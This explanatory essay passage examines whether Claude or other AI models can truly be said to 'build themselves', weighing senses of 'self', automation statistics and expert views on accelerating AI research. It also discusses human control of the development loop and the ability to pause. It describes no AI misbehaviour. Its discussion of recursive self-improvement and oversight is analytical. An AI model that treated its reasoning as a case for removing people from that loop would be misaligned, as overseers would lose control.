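The claim that Claude helps to create itself makes sense if "itself" covers both the early versions and the finished model. Taken literally, it is impossible, because Claude would have to exist before it could help. Salvaggio (2026), in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, asks what the "self" in such phrases is, and whether they are true depends largely on the answer.

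The "itself" in "AI building itself" could be a single running copy of a model. An agent that writes a better training program does not become more capable by doing so, because the benefit goes to a model that people train later. A running copy can improve its own notes or tools, as agents in earlier examples did, but this is not what companies mean by AI building AI.

The "self" could instead be a particular set of weights, which is what engineers usually mean by a model. In that sense, the claim that AI is building itself is normally false. When Claude Mythos Preview writes code for training a later model, the training changes the later model's weights, and Mythos Preview's own weights stay the same.

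GPT-5.3-Codex comes closer to building itself. If its engineers continued training from the weights of the early versions, those versions became the finished model. In that case, the model contributed to its own training, as a student contributes to her education by pointing out a mistake in her textbook. But it did not train itself, and OpenAI's engineers still decided what to do with its diagnoses.

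"Claude" is also the name of a product line, and in this sense Claude does help build Claude. But the name alone does not connect one model to the next. If Anthropic used Claude to build a model with a completely different design and sold it under another name, the engineers and agents would have done the same work, but few people would call it self-improvement. Anthropic could also use the name for a model that earlier Claude models had done nothing to build.

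The remaining candidate is the company, including its staff, computers and models. Anthropic does improve itself recursively, because better models help its researchers build still better ones. Other technology has long worked this way. Programmers routinely use one version of a compiler, the program that translates code into instructions for a computer, to produce the next. The difference at AI companies is that the tool can now do more of the thinking.

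*Four views of AI automation* suggests that the lab and the model will become harder to tell apart. As models take over employees' decisions and start doing things no employee ever did, more of the company's work will be done by its model. In the extreme case, where the model made every decision, the company would improve itself only through the model improving its successors. At present, people at the company still make too many of the important decisions for "the AI is building itself" to be a good description of what the company does.

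### Is any of this new?

John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell University, told the Associated Press that a kind of recursive self-improvement has been going on for years, with researchers using one generation of models to write code for the systems that create the next. He added that when prominent researchers tried to get models to train and improve new AI systems, they got minor improvements rather than large creative leaps.

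This is a good answer to anyone who thinks companies crossed a line in 2026, but a difference of degree can still be large. Claude's share of the code at Anthropic rose from a few per cent to more than 80% in little over a year, and the share of research it led rose from under 1% to 26% in about six months. Anthony Aguirre, a physicist who heads the nonprofit Future of Life Institute, replied in the same article that research speeds up as AI does more of it, because AI works much faster than people. He thinks companies are now much closer to the larger leaps that Thickstun found missing.

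Salvaggio doubts that the trend will lead there. He argues that recent gains come largely from reinforcement learning on tasks whose answers a program can check, such as mathematics and coding. This explains why models have become much better at writing code, but it gives no reason to expect equal progress in deciding which research is worth doing. He cites the shadow evaluations, in which agents wrote working code but failed to rethink research that had gone wrong.

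He also compares a closed loop of AI systems to a microphone placed too near its own loudspeaker. Agents running on the same model tend to choose similar tasks, so without varied input they would amplify what they already do. The experiment on weak-to-strong training somewhat supports this, because its agents settled on similar ideas until people gave each one a different direction.

In Anthropic's present loop, researchers still choose new directions and compare the results with outside tests, so the loop is not closed in this way. Salvaggio's argument is therefore a reason to doubt that progress would continue if people withdrew, but not that AI has already sped up progress.

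On research judgement, Anthropic also replies that breakthroughs such as the transformer are rare, and that most progress comes from making something larger, seeing what breaks and fixing it. If so, Claude could speed up research a great deal without ever having an original idea. The 1.9 is consistent with this, but it does not show that the pace will keep rising, because the remaining steps may be harder to automate, and however quickly an agent can design experiments, running them takes computer chips. METR saw no major obstacle in the next 12 months, but its view of the possible obstacles changed several times during the assessment, and it is not confident in that conclusion.

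More data may not settle the disagreement soon. CSET's *When AI Builds AI*, based on an expert workshop in July 2025, found that people who expect an acceleration and people who expect a plateau make different assumptions about how AI research works. If the share of work that Claude leads rises, someone who thinks research is mostly a matter of running many experiments will see a step towards full automation, while someone who thinks it depends on a few rare insights can accept the same figure and still expect progress to stall.

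People can agree that the present speed matters without settling whether it comes from a machine that improves itself or from engineers with very good tools. McCandlish points out that the pace of progress determines how quickly the risks grow. If models improve twice as fast, a safety test that takes six months to design will be ready only after the models have made what used to be a year's progress.

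The difference between Claude writing most of Anthropic's code and AI building itself affects who can slow development down. Anthropic has said it would expect to slow or pause development if its main competitors verifiably did the same. It can make that offer because its staff still decide which models to train.
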